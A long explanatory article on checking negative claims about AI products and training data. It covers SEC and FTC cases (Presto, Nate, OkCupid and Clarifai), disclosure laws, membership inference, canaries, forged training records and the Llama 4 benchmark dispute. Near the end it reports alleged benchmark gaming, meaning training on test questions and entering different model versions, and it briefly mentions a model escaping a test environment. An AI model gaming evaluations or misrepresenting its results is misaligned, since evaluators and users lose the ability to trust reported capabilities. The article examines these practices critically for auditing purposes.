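Presto corrected its claims only after it learned that the SEC was investigating. In November 2023 it disclosed that over 70% of orders needed a human agent. Gizmodo's *The Secret Behind AI Drive-Thrus* contrasted this with Presto's August claim that the product took over 95% of orders "without any human intervention". In December Presto explained that even the 70% figure applied only to the pilot sites, and that agents handled every order at most other locations. A financial analyst who covered the company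 did not know how much of the work humans did until reading the November filing.

The SEC charged Presto with negligence under Section 17(a)(2), and the company settled in January 2025 without admitting the findings. The SEC imposed no penalty, taking into account Presto's poor finances, cooperation and corrections.

The SEC found that Presto had no adequate basis for saying that the Hi Auto units eliminated human order taking, because it didn't know in detail how much human help Hi Auto used. Many companies build products on somebody else's model, and one that promises "no human reads your messages" while sending those messages to a supplier's model could be making the same mistake.

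### Nate's automation rate

The government alleges a more deliberate deception at Nate, which promised that its app could complete purchases on any shopping website with a single tap. In its *Complaint* (2025), the SEC accuses the founder, Albert Saniger, of raising over $42 million by lying about how the app worked. Saniger's pitch to one investment fund described an assistant "able to transact online without human intervention". No court has ruled on the allegations.

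Before the fund invested, one of its employees asked Saniger how often a human needed to get involved. On February 28, 2020, Saniger allegedly replied that the success rate was between 93% and 97%, and above 99% on the sites that mattered most to Nate's target customers. His answer came with conditions, such as counting only "the automation piece" and leaving out failures like declined credit cards. But those conditions would hardly excuse the answer if, as the SEC alleges, contract workers were completing virtually every order by hand. The fund invested $4 million five weeks after his reply. In June 2021, the month Nate closed a second round worth about $34 million, an employee messaged Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero".

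The fund had tried the app before investing, and its purchase went through. According to the SEC, Saniger had engineers stand by during demonstrations and gave them a "VIP" list of investors' email addresses so that workers could complete the investors' orders promptly. Prosecutors make similar allegations in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. They also allege that Saniger restricted access to the dashboard showing the automation rate and told employees the figures were a trade secret.

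In late 2021 Nate began to use bots, simple programs that work only on websites they have been trained on. The app could then complete a significant share of orders without human help. This made the claim about humans partly true, but according to the SEC, Nate still lacked the AI it had advertised. In June 2022 the technology publication The Information cast doubt on the company's use of AI. Nate failed to complete its next funding round and closed in January 2023, and its investors lost almost everything.

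Prosecutors charged Saniger in April 2025 with securities fraud and wire fraud, each of which carries up to 20 years in prison. The SEC's parallel civil case seeks penalties, repayment and a ban on running public companies. MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025) reported his plea that December. He is allowed to live in Spain on a $250,000 bond. Both cases were still at an early stage in mid-2026. The court had set a September deadline for pretrial motions in the criminal case and a status conference for November 5. Quinn Emanuel calls it the first case over AI disclosures to head towards trial instead of a settlement, so it could be the first real test of the government's theory.

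Saniger faces prison, while Presto paid nothing in a case with similar facts. *Evolution of AI washing enforcement*, an analysis by the law firm White & Case, attributes the difference to prosecutors' growing confidence in AI cases. That may be part of the reason, but the alleged conduct also differs. Presto's executives argued about misleading terms and left them in place, whereas Saniger allegedly staged demonstrations and hid the figures from Nate's staff.

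### How to check for hidden workers

A successful demonstration proves very little about whether humans are involved, because the customer gets the same result either way. In its case against the blood-testing company Theranos, the SEC similarly alleged that the company ran most samples on modified commercial machines while crediting its own analyser. Patients would have received a test result from either machine.

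Internal records are much better evidence. People at both Presto and Nate knew how many orders the software completed alone, and Nate tracked this on a dashboard. An investor could ask for that dashboard and a random sample of order logs, then compare them with the company's payments to contractors. Suppose an app handles 10,000 orders a day and a worker can enter 200. The company needs 50 workers a day if humans enter every order, but only one or two if 97% of orders are automated. Falsifying the dashboard would be easier than hiding the wages of the other 48 workers.

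This makes "no human involved" easier to check than most negative claims. Human labour takes time and money on every order, whereas copying a customer's file into a training set costs almost nothing. Someone without access to the records could place orders at busy and quiet hours, from accounts the company doesn't recognise, and time them. Saniger allegedly told one fund that the average order took ten seconds, which the SEC says was far too fast for manual work.

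Accidents can reveal hidden labour too. According to CBS News, the indictment alleges that a tropical storm in the Philippines in October 2021 created such a backlog that Nate opened a second call centre in Romania. The storm would not have slowed software running in a data centre elsewhere. Investors probably didn't notice the backlog, because Saniger allegedly had staff process investors' orders first.

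These methods work best when humans do nearly everything. If workers handled only 3% of orders, an outsider timing purchases could easily mistake the delays for slow websites. And no test can settle a claim that doesn't specify which humans it means. Presto's rates referred to restaurant staff, and after the 2022 article Saniger allegedly still maintained that people completed purchases only in "edge cases". A checkable claim would give the share of all orders that nobody anywhere entered or corrected, for a stated period and version of the product. Customers also have reason to care, since a person who enters a purchase by hand can presumably see the buyer's address and payment details.

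### Is it safer to say nothing?

Companies accused of misleading investors often argue that their statements were puffery, meaning praise or optimism too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. In 2019 a federal appeals court accepted this argument from the health insurer Cigna, whose investors had sued over general statements about its integrity and commitment to obeying the law. "We take privacy seriously" would probably count as puffery, but "95% of orders without human intervention" would not, because the figure can be checked.

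A second defence protects forward-looking statements, such as forecasts and plans. Under a 1995 law, a public company can defeat private lawsuits over a prediction if it labelled the prediction as forward-looking and gave meaningful warnings about what might go wrong. The defence might cover "We expect to need no human agents by next year", but it would not cover Presto's claim that its product was already eliminating human order taking, since that claim described the present.

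Phrasing a claim as a belief may not protect a company. The Supreme Court explained in *Omnicare* (2015) that if a company says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer, the statement could mislead investors even if it is sincere. "We believe our model cannot help build a weapon" might likewise mislead them if nobody had tested the model.

The Supreme Court gave companies a further reason to keep quiet in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024). Investors complained that Macquarie, which owned a business that stored fuel oil, had not warned them about a coming international limit on sulphur in ships' fuel. The Court ruled unanimously that pure silence does not violate Rule 10b-5(b), the part of the rule on misleading statements, even if another rule required the company to speak. A half-truth, which leaves out something needed to make a statement accurate,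 still violates it. In the Court's example, a child who eats a whole cake and doesn't mention it is silent, while one who admits only to having had dessert tells a half-truth.

If a developer trains on some customers' conversations but says nothing about training, investors have no claim under Rule 10b-5(b). If it says "we do not train on your data" and leaves out exceptions that investors would care about, it has told a half-truth. A statement that lists the exceptions is about as safe as silence, provided that it is true and the developer keeps checking that it is.

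Staying silent doesn't always protect a company, either. The SEC can still enforce its own disclosure rules, and investors can sue if a company leaves required facts out of the registration statement for a share offering. The Court also declined to decide whether silence could be part of a fraudulent scheme under other parts of Rule 10b-5. In practice, a company often can't stay silent, because potential investors ask questions, as the fund's employee asked Saniger, and business customers want to know what happens to their files.

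Securities law still encourages companies to make vague claims, because it is hardest on precise ones. This is bad for the public, since precise claims are the most useful to anyone trying to check them. The FTC took nearly the opposite approach in IntelliVision, where the company had to support every reasonable meaning of "zero bias".

### Enforcement in 2026 and the leading developers

The SEC filed 348 enforcement actions in the year to September 2026 (SEC, 2026), down from 456 the year before (regalert.today, *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025*, 2026). But in October its enforcement director, David Woodcock, said the agency was examining what AI companies tell investors (EconoTimes, *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action*, 2026), though he did not name any companies.

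Many of the newer cases involve familiar kinds of fraud. In April, prosecutors charged two former executives of iLearningEngines, which sold itself as an AI education company. Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026) describes the alleged misconduct as conventional accounting and securities fraud. *Fake signals, frozen accounts* (Romero, 2026) reports an SEC lawsuit over a crypto trading platform that allegedly used bogus AI signals to take $12.5 million from more than 300 people.

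Investors filed seven AI-related securities class actions in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 16 in 2025, according to Cornerstone Research figures cited by Quinn Emanuel.

None of these government cases is based on a leading developer's claim about safety or training data. The nearest precedent is older and doesn't involve AI models. In 2019 Facebook paid $100 million to settle SEC charges that it had described misuse of users' data as only a possibility when it knew that a developer had already misused some. Facebook did not admit the charges. The same reasoning could apply to an AI company that warns investors its models "might" escape a test environment after one already has.

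Anthropic's planned stock market listing may test when a false claim about AI becomes securities fraud. The company filed for the listing in October 2026 and warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the filing still plays down the danger. If the offering goes ahead, people who buy the shares will be able to sue over a material misstatement in the registration statement without proving that Anthropic intended to deceive them. The legal protection for forward-looking statements doesn't cover initial public offerings.

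A successful lawsuit of this kind would compensate only shareholders, and only for their losses on the shares. Customers whose confidential files ended up in a training set would get nothing. If the extra data improved the model and nobody found out, shareholders might have profited.

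## What happens when a company breaks a promise about personal data?

Most people who rely on a company's promises about personal data are its users, not its shareholders, so securities law does not protect them. In the United States, the FTC can treat a broken privacy promise as deception, under the same test it applies to advertisements. Its case against the dating site OkCupid shows that enforcement can be slow, even after one of the companies involved has told a newspaper what happened.

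### OkCupid's photos

In 2014 OkCupid said in its privacy policy that it did not share users' personal information except as the policy indicated, or after notifying them and letting them opt out. The policy allowed sharing with service providers, business partners and sister companies, and in response to legal demands such as subpoenas.

The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* sets out what allegedly happened that September. The chief executive of Clarifai, an image recognition company, emailed one of OkCupid's founders to ask for large sets of user photos. The founders had invested in Clarifai, and OkCupid gave it access to nearly three million photos, along with users' locations and demographic details. OkCupid's president and chief technology officer helped with the transfer. Clarifai paid nothing, did no work for OkCupid and signed no agreement limiting its use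 of the data.

The public learned of this in July 2019 from The New York Times' *Facial Recognition Tech Is Growing Stronger, Thanks to Your Face*. Clarifai's founder, Matthew Zeiler, told the newspaper that OkCupid's founders had given him access to the photos. He used them to build software that could detect age, sex and race, according to Global Dating Insights' *OkCupid Profiles Reportedly Used to Train Facial Recognition Algorithms*. OkCupid replied that it "did not enter into any commercial agreement" with Clarifai.

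That reply may well have been literally true, since the FTC itself says there was no payment or formal agreement. But it was a poor defence, because the lack of any business relationship is why the FTC thinks the transfer broke the privacy policy. If Clarifai had been a business partner, one of the policy's exceptions might have covered the transfer. OkCupid went further in its replies to users who asked, writing that "any implication that OkCupid released users' information" to Clarifai was false.

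### The fight over the documents

A user in Illinois sued Clarifai under the state's biometric privacy law, but a federal court dismissed the case in 2021 because it had no jurisdiction over the company. Clarifai had sold data to only two customers in Illinois, for a total of seven cents, according to Privacy World's *Following Court Win on BIPA Claims, FTC Ramps Up Investigation* (2022).

The FTC can legally demand a company's internal documents. In March 2020 it sent such a demand, called a civil investigative demand, to Match Group, which owns OkCupid. Match claimed it could withhold many of the documents because the law protects lawyers' communications with their clients and work for them. In a court filing quoted in National Law Review's *Could there be Trouble in Paradise for Match Group, Inc.?* (2022), the FTC complained that Match was withholding "nearly every responsive internal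 communication". On May 26, 2022, the FTC asked a federal court to enforce the demand.

Biometric Update's *Match.com wants FTC court proceedings over users' biometric data privacy kept quiet* reports that 136 documents were in dispute. Match asked the court to seal the whole case and let it argue under a pseudonym. The judge refused to seal everything but let Match's own filings stay sealed for the time being. Match also accused the FTC of improper motives and asked to collect evidence of them. Law360's *Match Group's Discovery, Seal Motions Denied In FTC Enforcement Action* reported in May 2023 that a magistrate judge had rejected that request. The FTC says it eventually succeeded in enforcing its demand.

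The FTC announced a settlement with OkCupid and a Match subsidiary on March 30, 2026. Under the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), the companies neither admit nor deny the allegations and pay nothing. The FTC cannot fine companies for this type of violation, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026).

The order bans the two companies from misrepresenting how they handle personal information, for 20 years from the date a judge enters it. The ban covers only OkCupid and any dating service that succeeds it, not Match's other services, such as Tinder and Hinge. The companies must also report on their compliance under oath and hand over documents when the FTC asks. The FTC's staff may pose as customers, which could expose a misleading privacy setting but would not have revealed the transfer to Clarifai, because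 customers couldn't see it. The law firm Venable points out in *FTC OkCupid Settlement* that many earlier privacy orders required a company to run a privacy programme or notify people, which this one doesn't require.

### How long the claim survived

The transfer stayed secret for about four years and ten months, until Zeiler's interview appeared. The FTC then investigated, and filed its complaint six years and eight months after the interview. This was the first formal accusation against OkCupid, about eleven and a half years after the alleged breach.

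Such secrets probably tend to last longer than four years and ten months, because breaches that nobody discovers can't be counted. OkCupid's users were also lucky that the founder of the other company was willing to talk. A broken promise not to share data is easier to expose than a broken promise not to train on it, because sharing requires a recipient, who may keep emails or give interviews. If OkCupid had used the photos to train its own software, everyone who knew about it might have worked for OkCupid.

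### Did Clarifai delete the models?

The settlement doesn't bind Clarifai, which the FTC did not accuse of wrongdoing, and it doesn't require anyone to delete anything. But according to a document that Reuters saw, Clarifai certified to the FTC on April 7, 2026, that it had deleted the photos. The Next Web reports that on April 16 Clarifai told the office of Lori Trahan, a member of Congress, that it had deleted any models trained on the data and had not shared the data with third parties.

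These are negative claims too. Knowingly lying to a federal agency is a crime, so the certification deserves some weight, but it is still only the company's word.

To check Clarifai's statement, an inspector would need a list of every model the company had trained since 2014 and the data used to train each one. The inspector would also have to look for descendants of those models, because developers often build a new model by starting from an old one's weights or by training it on an old one's answers. Either way, the new model could retain something learned from the OkCupid photos without being trained on them. If "any models trained on the data" leaves out such descendants, the statement could be true while software developed with the help of the photos remains in use.

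Copies may also exist outside the company's control. Clarifai has contracted with the US military, for example, and a customer that received a model might still have it. It isn't known whether any licensed copies survive, or how long Clarifai used the models before deleting them.

Deleting the evidence has made all this harder. With the photos, an inspector could have tested whether Clarifai's current models showed signs of having learned from them, and compared those models with the old ones. OkCupid or its users may still have some of the originals, but it would have been better to check before the deletion. The FTC apparently had no order that would have let it require that.

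### Everalbum and orders to delete models

Users can sometimes test a promise about their data themselves, but the test can falsely reassure them. For example, the photo-app developer Everalbum promised to leave facial recognition off by default, but according to the FTC, it did so only in some jurisdictions. A user in one of them could have opened the app, found the feature off and reasonably but wrongly concluded that Everalbum was keeping its promise to everyone.

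After the 2021 settlement, the FTC's staff wrote that leaving out the geographical limit exposed the company to the same type of enforcement as an explicit misrepresentation. Many companies vary their data practices by country or state because privacy laws differ, and they could easily make the same mistake.

In some cases the FTC has not only banned future deception but also made companies delete products they built. Its orders may cover any product developed wholly or partly with unlawfully obtained personal data, including models and algorithms. FTC staff cite a 2023 case in which the agency and the Justice Department accused Amazon of illegally keeping children's voice recordings from its Alexa assistant.

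The reasoning is that deleting only the data would come too late, because training has already transferred what was useful in the recordings or photos into the model's weights. A company that deletes the files but keeps the model loses very little. An order that covers models developed "in part" with the data can be extremely expensive, because the company could lose a model trained mostly on lawful material over a small amount of wrongly used data. For a large developer, such an order would be a much stronger deterrent than the OkCupid settlement.

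But such an order is hard to enforce, for the same reasons that Clarifai's statement is hard to check. The FTC would have to know which models used the data, and a company that kept poor records might not know either. An order also works best against a company that both broke the promise and trained the model, whereas in this case OkCupid had made the promise and Clarifai had the models.

### Promises not to train, and quiet changes of terms

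In two blog posts in 2024, the FTC's staff explained how these principles apply to AI companies. In the first, they warned that a company that promises not to train on customers' data may be liable for breaking that promise "regardless of how or where the commitment was made", whether in an advertisement, the terms of service or a listing on an online marketplace. This helps customers because AI companies scatter their promises about data across many pages. A developer would find it hard to argue that a sentence on its help page didn't count because the formal contract didn't mention the subject.

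In the second post, the FTC staff wrote that if a company collects data under one set of commitments and then quietly rewrites its terms to allow AI training on that data, the change itself may be unfair or deceptive. They cited two precedents. In 2004 the agency charged Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading products, with changing its privacy policy, without telling customers or getting their consent, so that it could share their data. In 2023 it made a similar allegation against a genetic testing company.

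The staff wrote "may" because much depends on how the company makes the change. Anthropic at least didn't change its consumer terms quietly in August 2025, since everyone had to make a choice about training to keep using Claude. It is less clear how the staff would view a company that announces a change and then applies it to anyone who doesn't opt out, as GitHub did in 2026. They warn against using data for new purposes without clear notice and "affirmative express consent", and failing to opt out is a weak form of consent. That objection is weaker for data that customers supply after hearing about the change.

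Both posts are staff guidance and don't bind a court. They also date from the previous administration, although the OkCupid case suggests that the current FTC agrees with the basic point about privacy promises.

Outsiders can detect a change of terms fairly easily by saving the old page and comparing it with the new one. But this shows only what a company says about its data, and OkCupid allegedly broke its promise without changing the wording.

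### Laws that require disclosure

Some laws require developers to describe their training data whether or not they have promised anything. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, published by researchers at Stanford University in January 2026, identifies three false assumptions policymakers make about these laws: that the required information will serve the law's purpose, that companies will report it accurately, and that it will change how companies behave. The paper calls the resulting failures the specification gap, the enforcement gap and the impact gap.

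The specification gap is clearest in California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data, including whether it contains personal information. This might help someone who wants to avoid every model trained on personal information, but someone who wants to know whether a developer used their own photos needs "membership access", a yes or no answer about a particular item. The researchers found no current policy that requires such access.

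Weak enforcement matters most for claims about what a system does not do. AB 2013, California's law on disclosing training data, names no agency to enforce it and doesn't mention audits. The state's attorney general could probably sue under a general unfair competition law for up to $2,500 per violation, whereas fines under the EU's transparency rules can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. A developer that admits to training on personal or copyrighted material also risks lawsuits that could cost far more than a Californian penalty, so breaking the disclosure law may be cheaper than obeying it.

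Suppose a developer publishes a summary saying that its training data contains no personal information. If an outsider gets the model to recite somebody's home address, there is good reason to doubt the claim. Failing to extract any addresses shows little, because models can absorb material that they never repeat. Questioning the model also can't reveal whether people consented to the use of their data. Even an inspector with access to the training files could miss paraphrases and translations by searching only for exact phrases.

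The researchers compare these disclosures to nutrition labels, which many advocates of AI transparency hold up as a model. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration tested random samples and found that 48% of products misrepresented their vitamin A and C content. It later stopped checking labels this way. The labels were this inaccurate even though a laboratory can measure vitamin content. Training data is much harder to check, and no regulator routinely samples it.

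The impact gap would remain even if every disclosure were true. Most leading developers train on as much of the internet as they can, so a customer who dislikes this may have no alternative. Companies can also make a disclosure useless by admitting to too much. After the United States began requiring sesame on allergen labels, more foods listed it, because companies were less likely to be punished for listing sesame than for omitting it. An AI developer could similarly avoid making a false disclosure by writing that its data "may include personal information".

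The paper recommends giving one agency clear responsibility and enough money, and setting penalties in proportion to the violation. It also advises governments not to require unverifiable disclosures unless they also create a way to verify them. That seems too strict, because a statement nobody can check now can still be useful later if someone eventually reveals the facts. OkCupid's users couldn't check its privacy policy in 2014, but because the promise was in writing, the FTC had something to enforce when the facts came out.

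### Asking the company directly

Californians have a legal right to know what personal information a business has collected about them and how the business uses it. In principle, they could use this right to find out whether a developer had trained on their data. Jaiyesimi and Wang, in *Tech Policy Experts at NYU, UCLA, and USC Call On CPPA*, report that researchers at two Californian universities tried this with companies including OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. The replies gave little detail, and none addressed the request for training data. The companies also handled identity checks poorly.

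Jaiyesimi and Wang, then law students, drafted a comment asking California's privacy agency to state explicitly that the right covers AI training. They argue that the law already puts the burden on the business to supply the information or explain why it is exempt. The companies' silence doesn't show that they trained on the researchers' data, and some of them may not have known how to find out. Searching a huge body of text for a name could turn up hundreds of people who share that name, and would miss a photo without a caption. If a company had searched and replied that it found nothing, the researchers could not have repeated the search.

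## Can outsiders tell whether a model was trained on certain data?

When a company won't say whether it trained on someone's data, that person can try testing the model. Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a particular item was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) showed that it could work on models built with commercial services from Google and Amazon. Those models only sorted records into categories, and large language models have proved much harder to test. The test can give strong evidence that an item was used, but usually only if someone prepared for it before training began. Failing to detect an item is almost always weak evidence that it wasn't used.

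### How membership inference works

A language model predicts text piece by piece, and its loss on a passage measures how badly it predicted that passage. Training lowers the loss on the training data, so the simplest test classifies any item whose loss falls below some threshold as training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) uses this test as an illustration.

Some text is easy to predict whether or not the model was trained on it. A standard confidentiality clause will have a low loss even if the developer never used that particular contract, because thousands of other contracts contain nearly the same words. Stronger tests correct for this by comparing the model with reference models, which the tester trains on random samples of similar data, about half of which include the passage. Suppose the loss on a passage is usually about 2.1 in reference models trained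 on it and 2.4 in the others. A loss of 2.1 in the model under investigation would then suggest that it was trained on the passage. If both groups averaged 2.1, the same loss would not be evidence either way.

A test's power, or true positive rate, is the share of training items that it correctly flags. Its false positive rate is the share of items outside the training data that it wrongly flags. Flagging items more readily raises both rates. Researchers often summarise the trade-off in one number, the AUC, which is the probability that the test gives a random training item a higher score than a random item from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

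### What the tests can detect in language models

Several early papers on language models reported AUCs of about 0.8. But they often compared old articles with articles published after the model's training ended, so the tests may have been detecting the articles' dates. In fairer comparisons, such as those in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), the tests often did barely better than guessing. Those tests didn't use reference models, which left open whether a method that needs more computation would succeed.

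For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models with up to a billion weights each to test the computationally intensive method. Even with 128 reference models, the AUC stayed below 0.7 under typical training conditions, and for the largest model it was only 0.553. Repetition made detection easier, with the AUC rising from 0.62 to 0.74 when a small model went through half as much data twice.

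In one experiment, the best test available scored about 14 million passages on how likely they were to be in the model's training data, which contained half of them. Of the 1,000 passages with the highest scores, 713 were training data. Someone who went to court over one of those 1,000 passages would have had a 29% chance of being wrong, even with a laboratory's resources. The 713 passages that the test correctly identified were only about one in 10,000 of those it should have found.

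Results on newer models are similar. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 18 tests on OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data is public, so every answer could be checked. The researchers matched training passages with other passages on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality. Two tests tied for the best average AUC, 0.68. One of them, among the oldest and simplest, compares the model's loss on a text with how far a file-compression program can shrink it. Two tests that rely on prompting the model and reading its replies averaged 0.49, no better than chance, which is discouraging for anyone who has only a chat window. Without the matching, AUCs changed by as much as 0.42, sometimes up and sometimes down.

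The one exception was GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The five best tests detected its training items in the newer OLMo 3 models with AUCs between 0.95 and 1. Ordinary web pages and forum posts about mathematics were no easier to detect than other text, and repetition in the training data did not explain the difference. So a publisher of exam questions may have a much better chance than a blogger of detecting that a developer trained on their work.

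### The missing control group

Even a high AUC doesn't establish that a particular accusation is right. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that the accuser must show that the model's behaviour would be unlikely if the developer had left the data out. The direct way is to retrain the model many times without the data and count how often the test still makes the accusation. People outside OpenAI can't do this with ChatGPT because they don't know the rest of the training data or the exact training procedure, and they couldn't afford the retraining if they did. The false positive rate is therefore unknown, and a better test would have the same problem.

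Testers usually compare the texts in question with texts published too late for the model to have trained on them. But later news articles mention later events, and a model may predict them less accurately for that reason alone. A tester can make the two groups more alike by choosing articles from just before and just after the date data collection ended. This limits the test to a few weeks of material, and the developer may have collected that source a year earlier. Even a well-matched comparison group shows only how the model handles the texts in that group. In an extreme case, a test could be wrong half the time about one peculiar document but never wrong about the comparison texts.

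A related method, dataset inference, is more promising because it pools weak evidence from many items that belong to the same owner. Suppose a publisher has 1,000 pairs of interchangeable passages and releases one passage from each pair, chosen by tossing a coin. A test that picks the released passage 60% of the time is nearly useless for a single pair. Over 1,000 pairs, however, it would be right about 600 times, while random guessing would get more than 550 right in fewer than one trial in 1,000.

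It is hard to find passages that really are interchangeable. One proposal compares published articles with unpublished drafts by the same writers, but published articles tend to be more polished. Publication also affects what other people write, as an example from Zhang and colleagues shows. In it, J.K. Rowling picks the name "Harry Potter" at random from a list that also contains "Leo Osborne". Even if a developer removed every excerpt of the books from its training data, the model would still predict the Potter version more easily, because it had trained on encyclopedia entries, reviews and fan sites about Harry Potter. The test would then wrongly indicate that the developer had trained on the books.

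### Planting random text

The remedy is to plant a randomly chosen piece of meaningless text, which researchers call a canary. A newspaper could generate 1,000 strings of characters, pick one at random, and hide it in the code of a web page, where readers won't notice it but a program that collects web pages will copy it. The newspaper keeps the other 999 secret. Later, it ranks all 1,000 strings by the model's loss on each.

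If the developer never trained on the planted string, the model's predictions don't depend on which string the newspaper drew. The planted string then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one the model predicts best, and a 1 in 100 chance of ranking in the top ten. These odds hold for any model, so the test requires no retraining, and the unused strings provide a control group that the other methods lack.

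The method is particularly well suited to testing the promise "we do not train on your data". A business customer could put random strings in confidential files and upload the files to the service. Since the strings appear nowhere on the public web, the developer couldn't explain a first-place ranking by saying it had collected a copy from another site. The customer should lodge the list of strings and the result of the draw with a third party beforehand, so that the developer can't claim the customer chose the winning string afterwards. Unsuccessful tests matter too, because if 1,000 customers each tested an innocent developer this way, on average one would find their own string in first place.

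This test has practical obstacles. The customer needs the probability the model assigns to each string, which a commercial service may not reveal. The developer may routinely filter out gibberish before training. A string that appears once among billions of documents may leave no measurable trace, so the customer would do better to plant many.

Zhang and colleagues accept two other kinds of evidence. The first is a watermark, which hides the random choice in readable text by subtly favouring certain words. Researchers have detected watermarks when as little as 5% of the training text carried one, but hardly any customer supplies 5% of a leading model's data. The second is extraction, or getting the model to reproduce a long and distinctive passage word for word. Successful extraction is convincing, but Hayes and colleagues could not realistically extract any of the 713 passages they had correctly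 identified, because even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

### Why finding nothing proves little

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer trained on a certain file, and has a test that detects such training 30% of the time, with a false positive rate of 0.1%. In 2,000 cases like this, 1,000 developers used the file and 1,000 did not. The test flags 300 of the developers who used it and one who did not, so a positive result is almost always correct. The other 1,699 results are negative, but 700 of those developers did use the file. A negative result therefore lowers the probability only from 50% to about 41%.

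The test would need a power of about 95% to bring the probability down to 5%. For a single ordinary document, even 30% looks optimistic given what Hayes and colleagues found. A company that advertises a clean result should also publish the test's power, because nobody can interpret the result without it.

*Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that membership inference can miss paraphrases, which may keep a document's sensitive information. Searching the training files for exact phrases can miss them too.

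### Forged training records

Even with a copy of the weights or a record of the whole training process, outsiders may be unable to tell whether a model was trained on a particular item. At each step of training, a computer takes a small batch of examples, works out the average change that would improve the model's predictions on them, and adjusts the weights accordingly. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, showed that a different batch can produce almost the same average. A dishonest developer could therefore replace every batch in its records that contained a disputed item, a practice called forging. The weights would stay the same, and it would look as if the developer had never used the item.

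Duplicated data is the simplest case in which outsiders can't tell. Thudi and colleagues compare training to building a Lego castle with bricks borrowed from friends. If two friends own identical bricks, nobody can tell from the castle whose brick is in it. Similarly, if a news article appears on two websites and only one allowed the developer to use it, nobody can tell from the model which site's copy was used.

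In *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023) used forged training records as a defence against membership inference. Working with small image models, they forged records that left out a disputed picture and still passed the check. This worked for at least 98.8% of the pictures in a standard set of handwritten digits and 87.8% in a set of small colour images, but not for outliers, the pictures least like the rest. The result is mildly reassuring for anyone who plants random strings, which are about as unusual as text can be, although it may not carry over from pictures to language.

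Later work suggests that forged records are easier to spot than this implies. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) sets out conditions under which nobody can forge a training step exactly, and all the steps sampled in its experiments met them. But a checker can't always insist on an exact match, because repeating the same step on different chips gives slightly different results. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured these differences. When a forger replaced a whole batch, the error was usually at least 10,000 times as large, so a checker who repeated the step would notice. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) adds that data with the right effect is extremely unlikely to turn up by chance, so a successful forgery would probably be deliberate.

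It is less clear that this protects anyone against the developer of a large language model. The biggest model that Suliman and colleagues tested had fewer than six million weights. Forgeries were hardest to detect when the forger replaced only one example in a batch and the training used the low-precision bfloat16 number format. In some of those cases the error was no larger than the noise. Developers of large models commonly use that format with enormous batches, and they often train on most of their data only once, so a forger might need to alter just one step. A checker also needs the full training record, because nobody can establish what the developer left out by examining the weights alone. An outsider can get that record only with the developer's help or a court order.

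### Did Meta train Llama 4 on test questions?

AI companies advertise their models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. A high score means little if the developer trained the model on those questions, which researchers call contamination. Much of a model's reputation can therefore depend on the developer's claim that it did not train the model on the test.

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, the writer of an anonymous post alleged that the company's leaders had suggested mixing benchmark questions into the later stages of training. Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations* quotes the post, whose writer claimed to be resigning over the matter. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice-president for generative AI, replied that "that's simply not true and we would never do that", according to ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up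 Llama 4 benchmark scores*. He attributed the models' uneven performance to technical problems that would take several days to fix.

A separate complaint had better support. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* describes how Meta entered a special version of Llama 4, optimised for chat, in LM Arena, where people rate chatbots' answers. The label called the model experimental, but Meta didn't explain that the result came from a different version than the one people could download.

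In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *Results Were Fudged* presented this as confirmation that Meta had manipulated the benchmarks, which seems fair. But LeCun said the team had "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", which a company can do without training any of the models on the questions. He may also have known little about the training. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama. His admission is a good reason to distrust Meta's benchmark scores, but it does not contradict Al-Dahle's denial.

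Outsiders can investigate Llama 4 more easily than most commercial models. Meta let anyone download two of the models, so a tester can measure their loss directly, and benchmark questions may be unusually easy to detect if the GSM8K result carries over. The tester would still need a control group of similar questions that Meta couldn't have obtained. A positive result would not prove what the anonymous writer alleged, because people copy popular test questions across the web and a developer can easily train on them by accident. It isn't clear whether "trained on test sets" covers accidental training.

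### FrontierMath's held-out problems

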